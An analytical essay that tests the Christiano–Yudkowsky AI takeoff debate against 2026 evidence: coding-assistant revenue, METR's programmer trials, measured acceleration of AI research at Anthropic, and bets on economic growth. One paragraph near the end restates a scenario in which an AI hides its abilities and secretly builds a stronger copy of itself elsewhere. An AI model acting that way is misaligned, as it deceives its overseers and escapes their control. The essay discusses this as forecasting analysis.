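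*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need either a family of models of different sizes or scores that are already well above chance. They also need a test whose scores can be forecast. A company can now predict its next model's score on a coding benchmark fairly well, but it can't use these methods to find the loss at which a model could escape onto the internet.

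### Moving through the human range

In his first exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano had forecast that AI would "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that it would instead go quickly from much worse than humans to much better. This forecast does not depend on perplexity, but Christiano was not sure they could get a bet out of it.

He expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output matched that of people. After that, he thought, its impact would double in roughly a year, not weeks. Growth in total output would speed up around this point because the total is the sum of slow-growing human output and fast-growing AI output. For example, if human output stays constant and AI output doubles every year, the total grows by 33% in the year before the two are equal, 50% in the next year and 67% in the year after that. Growth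 accelerates markedly, but people have years to notice it.

The Olympiad provides dated scores for one task. By de Moura's estimate, the Grand Challenge project would probably have scored zero in September 2020. AI earned 28 points in July 2024 and 35 a year later. Christiano could fairly call this progress slow, since by this count AI took almost five years to go from zero to gold and improved by only one problem in the last year.

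Progress over the same record looks much faster if only points earned within the contest's time limit count, because the 2024 programs may have earned only seven that way. AI may therefore have gone from well below a medal to gold in twelve months. Both counts are valid, since the first measures what AI could do with as much time as it needed and the second measures what it could do under the same conditions as a contestant.

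The result also depends on whose abilities define the human range. Most adults would score close to zero at the IMO, so nearly the whole scale measures differences among unusually talented teenagers. A range from the average adult to the best mathematicians would be much wider, and AI would have entered it earlier and taken longer to cross it.

On the two-hour Atari test, by contrast, EfficientZero raised the best median score from less than half the human level to slightly above it in about a year. BBF later scored slightly below the human level. At least by median score, AI reached the human range quickly and then stayed near it.

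Christiano's forecast was about "many tasks", but he did not list them or say what counted as slow. Before anyone could judge the forecast, he and Yudkowsky would have needed to agree on the tasks, the time limits and the human reference group. Yudkowsky had not given a competing forecast. He answered that his more confident claims were about AI well beyond the human level, after the early "turbulence". A slow passage through the human range on a particular task would therefore be little evidence against his view, and a fast one would not show that he had predicted it.

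Progress also gets harder to measure beyond the human level. In the September chat, Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power a fixed task needed each year, or how much results improved for a fixed amount of resources. Yudkowsky thought such figures would be interesting but saw no reason to think they measured anything important. He also doubted that an Elo rating far above any human's, calculated from games among a few leading programs, still measured quite the same thing. Christiano agreed that Elo was "extremely problematic" at that level.

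## Whether revenue from coding assistants would grow smoothly or jump

Christiano had offered to forecast what people would pay for AI as well as how it would score on tests. In the September chat he did this for Codex, a language model for writing code that OpenAI had released that summer. He and Yudkowsky came closer to a bet on this than on any other subject that night.

### The exchange about Codex

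In their published log, Yudkowsky gave Codex as an example of a jump, writing that it had "suddenly popped into existence one day" at a surprisingly high level. He expected its ability to jump again over the years while outsiders imitated it. Christiano thought the starting level was low. He agreed that Codex made a radically better demo than earlier coding assistants, but they had not been useful and he thought Codex wasn't useful yet either. Yudkowsky had not tried it, though he had seen people online who seemed to find it useful.

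Christiano was more interested in when developers build the first version of a product. He argued that models improve fairly steadily as developers enlarge them, so a product arrives suddenly only if nobody builds it until it would already be very important. He thought developers usually build it somewhat earlier, and that it becomes more important as people improve it.

Christiano later put numbers on this. He said that if the world could end out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should also come out of nowhere. He expected the value of Codex to be modest compared with the cost of developing it. He thought revenue might climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky seemed to him to be saying that anything could happen, in which case Yudkowsky should be a little surprised each time the boring thing happened.

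Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He added that he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano took the forecast and he took "literally anything else but that".

### Why they did not bet

Those terms would have been bad for Christiano, because he had named one path for revenue and every other path would have counted in Yudkowsky's favor, including any in which Codex failed. Christiano replied that the bet would have to be an over/under, in which one man bets that revenue will end above an agreed figure and the other bets that it will end below. He said that big jumps in value would surprise him, but he doubted that a commercial failure would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky.

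Yudkowsky said that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated industry such as coding or AI companions. He was reluctant to bet on the future at all, but he sketched a bet in which nobody won if Codex stagnated, Christiano won if its income followed a smooth exponential, and he won if the income looked "jumpier". He asked how they could quantify that, and neither of them proposed a way.

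Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether revenue was a fair measure. Christiano thought it might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because many programmers would have to adopt the product, which could slow revenue growth even if the technology jumped. He expected usefulness to rise smoothly too, in steps that depended on when companies chose to release something. Yudkowsky was concerned that a company's revenue is not the same as the value it produces. With several competitors, prices could stay low, and a much better product might hardly change the industry's revenue. They then left the subject.

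### What coding assistants have earned

The most generous reading of Christiano's forecast puts revenue at $10 million a year by August 2021, the month before the chat. Revenue would then reach $320 million a year in August 2026 and pass $1 billion in 2028.

The clearest comparison is with Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that carries out whole programming tasks. The figures below are *run rates*, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. InterCapital reports that Claude Code passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, and PitchBook (2026) also gives $2.5 billion. The later figures are estimates by TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

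| Date | Christiano's forecast | Claude Code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $190 million | $1 billion | 5 |
| February 2026 | $230 million | $2.5 billion | 11 |
| End of April 2026 | $260 million | $10 billion | 38 |
| June 2026 | $290 million | $14 billion | 48 |
| 10 August 2026 | $320 million | $15.1 billion | 47 |

Under the forecast, revenue would not reach $15 billion until 2032. Large errors in the estimates would not change this comparison much, because the February figure, which Anthropic itself disclosed, was already 11 times the forecast.

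OpenAI now uses the name Codex for its own coding agent. TickerTrends estimated that product's revenue at $8.8 billion in August 2026, but this figure is much less reliable. OpenAI doesn't publish Codex revenue, so TickerTrends estimated what OpenAI earns from businesses and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex. By then, many Codex users were also not programmers.

Together the two products come to about $24 billion, or 75 times the forecast. Including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two other well-known coding assistants, would raise the total. Both pay Anthropic to use its Claude models, so adding their sales to Anthropic's whole revenue would count some money twice, but adding them to Claude Code's revenue would not. PitchBook credits Claude Code with 54% of coding by businesses. If that is a share of revenue, the whole business market was worth about $4.6 billion when Claude Code was earning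 $2.5 billion.

Adoption was fast in 2026 and competition from Codex did not keep Anthropic's income down, so the two objections from the chat turned out to matter little. According to 虎嗅网, active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of the year at more than 200 companies tracked by the firm Weave, while the cost per user more than doubled. Many engineers did not want to switch even as the price rose. Yudkowsky's point about value still partly holds, because customers may be getting much more out of these tools than they pay for.

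### Applying Christiano's measure of smoothness

In the comments under the log, Christiano proposed a measure that could have defined "jumpier" precisely. He guessed that most of the total logarithmic growth in machine translation revenue would come in years when that revenue less than tripled. On a logarithmic scale, going from $1 million to $2 million counts as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

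For example, suppose revenue doubles in each of four years and then grows fivefold in the fifth. The four slow years contribute four of the 6.3 doublings, or 63%, so the product passes. Christiano was not very confident about where to set the cutoff. He gave translation about a 60% chance of passing with a cutoff of three.

A full test on coding assistants needs a figure for every year, but the first and last figures settle most of it. Take $10 million in August 2021 and $24 billion in August 2026:

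- Revenue grew 2,400-fold, and log₃(2,400) ≈ 7.1, so it tripled about 7.1 times.
- To pass, slow years must contribute more than half of this, or over 3.5 triplings. Each slow year contributes less than one, so at least four of the five years must be slow.
- Four slow years multiply revenue by less than 3⁴ = 81. The remaining year must then multiply it by more than 2,400 / 81, or about 30.

Coding revenue could therefore pass only if it grew about 30-fold in a single year, which most people would call a jump. Steady growth between the same two points would be 4.7-fold every year and would score zero. Leaving out the doubtful Codex estimate makes little difference, because Claude Code's revenue alone would still have to grow 19-fold in one year. A starting figure below $10 million would make the test harder to pass.

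So coding revenue very probably fails Christiano's measure, but the failure is better evidence of fast growth than of a jump. He chose the cutoff for an industry he expected to double each year. A year of more than threefold growth would stand out in such an industry, but not in one where growth averages more than threefold.

Anthropic's total revenue shows the same problem with real figures for each period, though it is only a rough stand-in for coding revenue because it includes all other uses of Claude. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the run rates up to the end of 2025, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the latest.

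| Period | Run rate | Growth | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | $87 million to $1 billion | 11.5-fold | 36% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9-fold | 32% |
| December 2025 to October 2026 | $9 billion to $81 billion | 9-fold | 32% |

All of this growth came in periods when revenue at least tripled, so Anthropic scores zero. But on a logarithmic chart these four points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line from 2024 and 2025 would have given a fairly good forecast for 2026.

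Karnofsky's suggestion of looking for a year with four times as much change as any earlier year also gives contradictory results, depending on the scale. Anthropic's revenue in dollars changed about nine times as much in each period as in the one before, so both later periods count as jumps, but neither does on a logarithmic scale. Christiano and Yudkowsky would have had to choose the scale in advance, and that choice would have decided the bet.

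### Fast growth or a jump

Revenue figures over shorter intervals give mixed evidence for smooth growth. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February 2026, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion by late May. It never doubled from one of these months to the next. Someone watching closely would have seen revenue rise through every intermediate level, as Christiano expects when a technology gradually becomes more useful.

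But the growth rate varied widely. Claude Code's estimated revenue rose more than fivefold between February and June, which would have taken about two and a half years at the yearly doubling Christiano had forecast. Growth then slowed sharply. In the four weeks to 10 August revenue rose only 5.2%, a pace that would multiply it by 1.9 over a full year, close to Christiano's forecast. Part of this pattern may come from the way TickerTrends extrapolates. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the whole company's growth also slowed, with revenue rising about 2.5-fold in the second quarter and 45% in the third.

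Yudkowsky had offered to let Christiano win if there was a "smooth exponential in income", and a burst followed by a plateau does not fit that description. It may be what Yudkowsky meant by "jumpier", though he never said how sharp a burst had to be. Much of the burst would not show up in yearly figures.

Growth again looks smoother when competing products are counted together. While Claude Code's growth slowed, estimated revenue from Codex grew 20.8% in four weeks. The ratio of Claude Code's revenue to Codex's fell from 2.4 to about 1.7 in five weeks. Revenue across the industry kept growing, but tracking Claude Code alone would have shown an interruption. Christiano had named a single product, Codex.

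Christiano's case for gradual takeoff depends more on investment than on the shape of any curve. He told Yudkowsky that he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in an example picked for its success. In the comments, he said he would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year, but that someone spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year would be "the crazy part".

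Anthropic's accounts look much more like the first case. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion. These costs include running the models for customers, so the return on research alone was higher, but nothing in the accounts suggests that a small, cheap project suddenly earned a fortune.

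The larger investment figures help Christiano less than they first appear to, because much of the money came after Claude's success and could not have contributed to it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. At least $65 billion arrived in late May 2026, after most of Claude Code's growth. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. But the field was already crowded before Claude's success. OpenAI had a run rate above $20 billion at the end of 2025, more than twice Anthropic's, and was developing a direct competitor.

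Anthropic's rise past OpenAI is better evidence for Yudkowsky. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. By August its run rate was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, although Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cautions that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way. So a competitor could still overtake the leader within months, even though the industry was already spending billions. Christiano had never ruled this out, but he expected heavy investment to make it hard to pull ahead.

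Christiano's forecast of the market's size was much too low. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for picking out coding as a likely place for a jump in revenue. It is impossible to calculate how much, because he gave no probability and said that stagnation would not have surprised him either.

A large coding industry also fits Christiano's general view better than his own forecast did. He said in the same chat that AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year if technology companies just redirected their existing research spending. Yudkowsky expected regulation to limit most economic effects, but software was one of his exceptions. Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years without being AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised and listed "super Codex" among the things they might see by then.

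## Whether AI would speed up AI research by degrees

Coding assistants matter to the takeoff debate mainly because AI developers use them too. In the September chat, Christiano expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, and thought they would greatly speed up coding before the world ended or changed beyond recognition. This was part of his central forecast, that AI will automate AI research gradually.

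### The forecast and its arithmetic

Christiano said that AI would at some point double the speed at which the whole field, people and machines together, improved AI. The next doubling might take only six months, and the one after that three. Later that night he gave the doubling times as 12, 6 and 3 months. These figures were illustrations, and he attached no dates to them.

If the intervals keep halving, infinitely many of them fit into two years:

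12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

The smooth curve with these doubling times is P = 24 / (24 − t), where P is the pace of research as a multiple of its pace without AI, and t is the number of months since AI began to help.

| Months since AI began to help | Pace of research | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 18 | 4 | 6 |
| 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 1.5 |

This curve has no jump, but half the time is gone when the pace first doubles. Someone who waits for an eightfold speed-up before preparing has three months left. (In practice, a shortage of chips or something else would stop the growth before it became infinite.) So a takeoff that is gradual in Christiano's sense gives some warning, but it may be short.

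The intervals halve only if each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before. If ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes r times as much research as the last, each interval is r/2 times the previous one. For r below 2, all the doublings together take 12 / (1 − r/2) months, which is four years when r = 1.5. When r = 2, every doubling takes 12 months, so the pace grows exponentially and there is no final date. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Neither man put a number on r in the chat, though it determines whether the doublings speed up or slow down.

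Christiano thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He asked why it should overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. That view seemed to him like predicting that human culture would overtake biological evolution only once culture was infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when in our ancestors' history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution.

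Christiano allowed one large exception. He thought a hard takeoff "very likely" if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. Research would then jump straight to four or eight times its earlier pace, without first going through the smaller doublings in speed.

### Gatekeepers and prototypes

Yudkowsky first tried to establish what would count as AI speeding up AI research. He gave the example of a narrow AI that helps design a chip, and researchers who use that chip to write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said this would count only if the entire field moved twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, given its actual bottlenecks.

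Yudkowsky replied that the forecast could then never come true if a human gatekeeper became the main bottleneck. Christiano agreed and said that he would have been wrong in that case. If a tenth of the work has to pass through people who work at the old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, or twice as fast if half the work does. The measured pace could therefore level off while the AI kept improving, but the limit would no longer apply if the AI found a way around the gatekeepers.

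Yudkowsky's main reply was that it would not be very surprising if nobody had used a "weird powerful prototype" to automate large parts of AI research, either because earlier versions were no good for it or because big companies had not adopted them. He compared it to an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its makers about one particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he did not expect it at the leading edge, where projects have already found the easy improvements. He argued that if a prototype could take off in a day, some system years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

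They also disagreed about the last step, when people leave AI research entirely. Christiano had argued in "Takeoff Speeds" that by then people would be contributing only modestly, so their departure would not suddenly remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky thought this mattered little to his own view and poorly described how horses left road transport or how humans left Go.

### Why no bet followed

When Christiano talked about AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen". Christiano was pleased because this looked like a real disagreement. He expected AI to gradually automate research while the world still existed. But Yudkowsky did not want to sound definite before he understood the claim.

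Christiano had earlier asked whether one could measure how fast human researchers improve AI. Yudkowsky answered "obviously not" and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. He had a rough feeling that something had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he couldn't say what. Christiano conceded that it is hard to discuss automating progress with someone who rejects the idea that progress has a pace. He suggested that the hard part might be combining many tasks into one measure that anyone cared about.

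Even with a good measure of research speed, a bet would not have settled the disagreement. Yudkowsky had complained that Christiano's early milestones could all come true without Christiano's conclusion following, so a doubled pace of research would not have refuted Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky would have won most clearly if takeoff came with no visible speed-up beforehand, but then nobody would be left to collect the winnings. The conversation moved on to Go ratings and then to Codex, and neither man ever named a specific speed-up and a date for it.

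### Two trials with programmers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure part of the effect. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the programmers had expected it to make them faster.

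The second trial, which began in August 2025, included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that in this trial AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half their tasks, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably worsened the selection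 bias.

The change from the first trial to the second is in the direction Christiano expected, towards slightly less crappy assistants, but the second trial can't show how large the change was because the tool had become useful enough to make the comparison unreliable. The trials also measured how long programmers took to complete tasks in open-source projects, which is only part of what determines the pace of AI research.

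### Anthropic's pace

In autumn 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, a measure much closer to what Christiano had in mind. METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

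The published part of the case is based on Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

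Outsiders can't check the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The 80% in particular is a judgement, and readers can't see what it was based on.

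Whether the data show a jump or a steeper slope depends on which models one includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased internal models make that reading untenable. Christiano's feedback should produce a steeper slope. But the public learned of the steeper slope from an outside audit, and in the meantime the strongest models were at work inside the company that built them, which is fairly close to Yudkowsky's prototypes.

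Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the talks that followed the September chat and now works at METR, did not work on the assessment but has estimated what it implies for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If AI doubles the overall rate while compute grows as before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. (If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.) Cotra uses a range of two to three.
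2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which agrees surprisingly well with this. Self-reports deserve some suspicion, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. Still, the calculation shows how much the bottlenecks matter. Christiano insisted on measuring the output of the whole system, which only doubles when each researcher becomes ten times as productive.

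Anthropic has adopted a safety threshold close to Christiano's milestone. As Cotra describes it, the company will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. This definition answers Yudkowsky's question about the vertical axis about as well as anyone has, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, so a bet on it would be in dispute today. In its public report in August, the company said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks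 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Other developers and possible bottlenecks

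Christiano's milestone was about the whole field, and the evidence is weaker outside Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year. If that is right, Yudkowsky's gatekeepers are not yet slowing the company much. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't judge how strong the finding is.

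Progress could still jump late if a bottleneck formed. If people still did one part of the research, such as inventing new training methods, after AI had sped up the rest, a model that learned to do that part could greatly speed up the whole process. Christiano answered that people would be adding little by the time AI replaced them, but that would not be true in this case.

### How long the process might take

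The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

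They projected a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 if progress continues at its recent rate, and in mid-2028 if they instead extrapolate from what Anthropic's staff report about their own productivity. Their full model, which includes the feedback from automation, gives February 2027 assuming a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The date moves later if one also assumes a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

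Those last two figures can be compared with Christiano's illustration from 2021. On the curve P = 24 / (24 − t), the pace rises from 1.2 to 1.7 in just under six months, almost exactly the interval between May and November. The curve would then end about 14 months later, around January 2028. The match is partly luck, because Christiano picked round numbers and both of the later figures are uncertain. Those figures also describe only one company, and the curve assumes that ideas do not get harder to find.

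The forecasts are not independent evidence either. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was their main reason for changing their minds, and Cotra's calculation also starts from it. Other measures looked slower. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The group now estimates that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the same scenario.

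Even people who follow these numbers closely did not expect the change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was then less than 4%. A change that is gradual in the data can therefore still surprise the people watching it, which removes some of the practical benefit that Christiano hoped for from a gradual takeoff.

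Christiano has been right so far that AI would be moderately helpful to AI research for a while before it was very helpful. Yudkowsky had said the gap between the two might be a month or an hour. By the AI Futures Project's figures, it has already lasted at least half a year. The condition for Christiano's exception has not arisen, because the leading companies use AI for research as eagerly as they can, but they could still create it deliberately. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its improvement of AI. If companies stopped using AI in research but kept adding chips and improving models in other ways, the end of the pause could bring the sudden takeoff that Christiano described.

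A gradual start is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than it may seem. One scenario he sketched in 2021 begins with an AI working on a dozen experiments inside DeepMind and tentatively helping to build smaller AIs. The company then sets the next version to work on itself and gives the result ten times the computing power. That AI learns to hide its abilities and secretly builds a stronger copy elsewhere. The events of 2026 fit the opening of this scenario as well as they fit Christiano's view, and a capability index would not detect the later part because it measures only the abilities a model displays.

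## Why a bet on world economic growth could not pay both sides

Christiano and Yudkowsky's clearest long-range disagreement was about world economic growth. In their published September chat, Christiano proposed another bet, that gross world product (GWP) would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely, though it might happen too late to be a helpful test. Yudkowsky thought growth that fast would be hard to reach.

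Christiano asked whether they had found a bet, but immediately saw that only he could collect on it. He could win as soon as statisticians reported a year of fast growth. Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended without such a year, and then nobody would be left to pay him or admit that he had been right.

### Why Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth

Yudkowsky thought the economy had become closed to improvements that took only a little cleverness. He said that aeroplanes and medical technology cost what they do mainly because of regulation, and that houses are mostly illegal to build. His example of an exception was Bitcoin. E-gold, an earlier digital currency, was already illegal, so a 10% better version would have been useless, and someone had to invent a currency that could survive official hostility. He asked where there was room for a general AI revolution if the AI could not overthrow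 governments.

Christiano answered by listing things people could build, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments might refuse to allow this, but it was unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that the entire developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators make the same mistakes without anyone coordinating them. He suggested only one way to reach 10% growth, in which someone gets a powerful language model well before their political opponents and uses it to fake mass support on Twitter for looser housing rules.

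Even so, Yudkowsky's view allowed for limited AI to spread through enough industries to produce 10% growth in a year. He said he would happily admit that this sounded much more like Christiano's forecast. Such a year could therefore have earned Christiano credit, but it would not have refuted Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky also wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and Christiano agreed. For example, if output falls by 5% one year and grows by 10% the next, it ends only 4.5% above where it started. Yudkowsky remembered the normal growth rate as about 5%, while Christiano looked it up during the conversation and found 3–4% for most years since 2010 and 5.5% for 2006–2007.

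### The terms Christiano offered in 2022

Christiano made a fuller offer in the comments under his Olympiad post. He gave a greater than 25% chance that the world would have four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that automation explained the growth.

This is a milder event than the four-year doubling in "Takeoff Speeds", since four years of 10% growth raise output by only about 46%. Christiano's probability was still far from "very likely", probably because of the deadline. He said he would give higher odds with a later deadline, but that this would make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

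To let Yudkowsky win before the end, Christiano proposed settling early once the end looked too close for four years of fast growth. He gave two examples of when this would apply:

- The economy grows by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.
- It becomes clear that AI research done by AI will reach a singularity, a change too fast for people to follow, before there is time for rapid growth.

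He called the arrangement "kind of unsatisfying" and the conditions somewhat arbitrary, and he was open to better ones.

The growth condition would not help Yudkowsky in the future he thought most likely, where growth stays ordinary until the end. The other condition could apply in that future, but only if Christiano recognised the danger in time. When they discussed this in September, Yudkowsky saw some tiny value in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano thought that everything would probably be clearer by then anyway, but Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about people's ability to notice.

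The terms could also have been unfair to Christiano. Suppose the economy grows by 12%, 25% and 60% in successive years, and then an AI takes over. Output has more than doubled in three years without doubling in any one of them, so Christiano's original forecast has come true. But he loses the bet because there is no fourth year.

The deadline gives Yudkowsky a way to win and be paid. If 2045 arrives after two decades of ordinary growth, Christiano's event has not happened. But this would mainly show that AI had developed slowly, which is weak evidence about how sudden its takeoff will be. Yudkowsky would also get little credit for the win. If he had given the event 5%, for example, and Christiano 25%, he would have gained about 0.3 bits if it did not happen and lost 2.3 if it did. So he could have won in some scenarios, but in his central one he would still have had to rely on Christiano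 conceding just before the end.

### A growth bet that can pay both sides

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a more exact bet, which five people made on X in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak by the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year before the quarter being measured. This rule addresses Yudkowsky's concern about pandemics, because a recovery to the earlier peak does not count as growth.

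MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The parties also agreed on the official data series, a procedure for close calls and a rule that the population includes only humans, so nobody has to decide whether the growth feels like automation.

Either side can collect, because Moll and Ho win if growth is still ordinary when the last figures come out in early 2034. The bet is therefore between explosive and ordinary growth, and it assumes that humanity survives in both cases. Someone who expected human extinction, as Yudkowsky does, could be right to join Moll's side but would not expect anyone to be alive to publish the final figure.

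### Paying the pessimist in advance

People who expect the end of the world can still bet money on it if the other side pays first. In the design Econlib (2012) described, the pessimist takes a dollar now and keeps it if the disaster comes. If it doesn't, the pessimist later repays the dollar with a normal return and a little extra.

Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in January 2017. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

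The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan. The objection is a strong one. Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan regarded the bet as primarily a forecast that real interest rates would stay below that. If the normal real rate is *r* and money is equally useful at both dates, Yudkowsky breaks even when the chance of the world ending is

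p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

That gives 50% at an interest rate of zero, 35% at 2% and roughly zero at 5.5%. An observer therefore can't infer Yudkowsky's probability from the bet without knowing how he values money now against money later. Yudkowsky also has to spend the $100 before the world ends to benefit from it. If he sets money aside to repay Caplan, he loses much of the advantage of being paid early.

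Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He joked that he was trying to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival.

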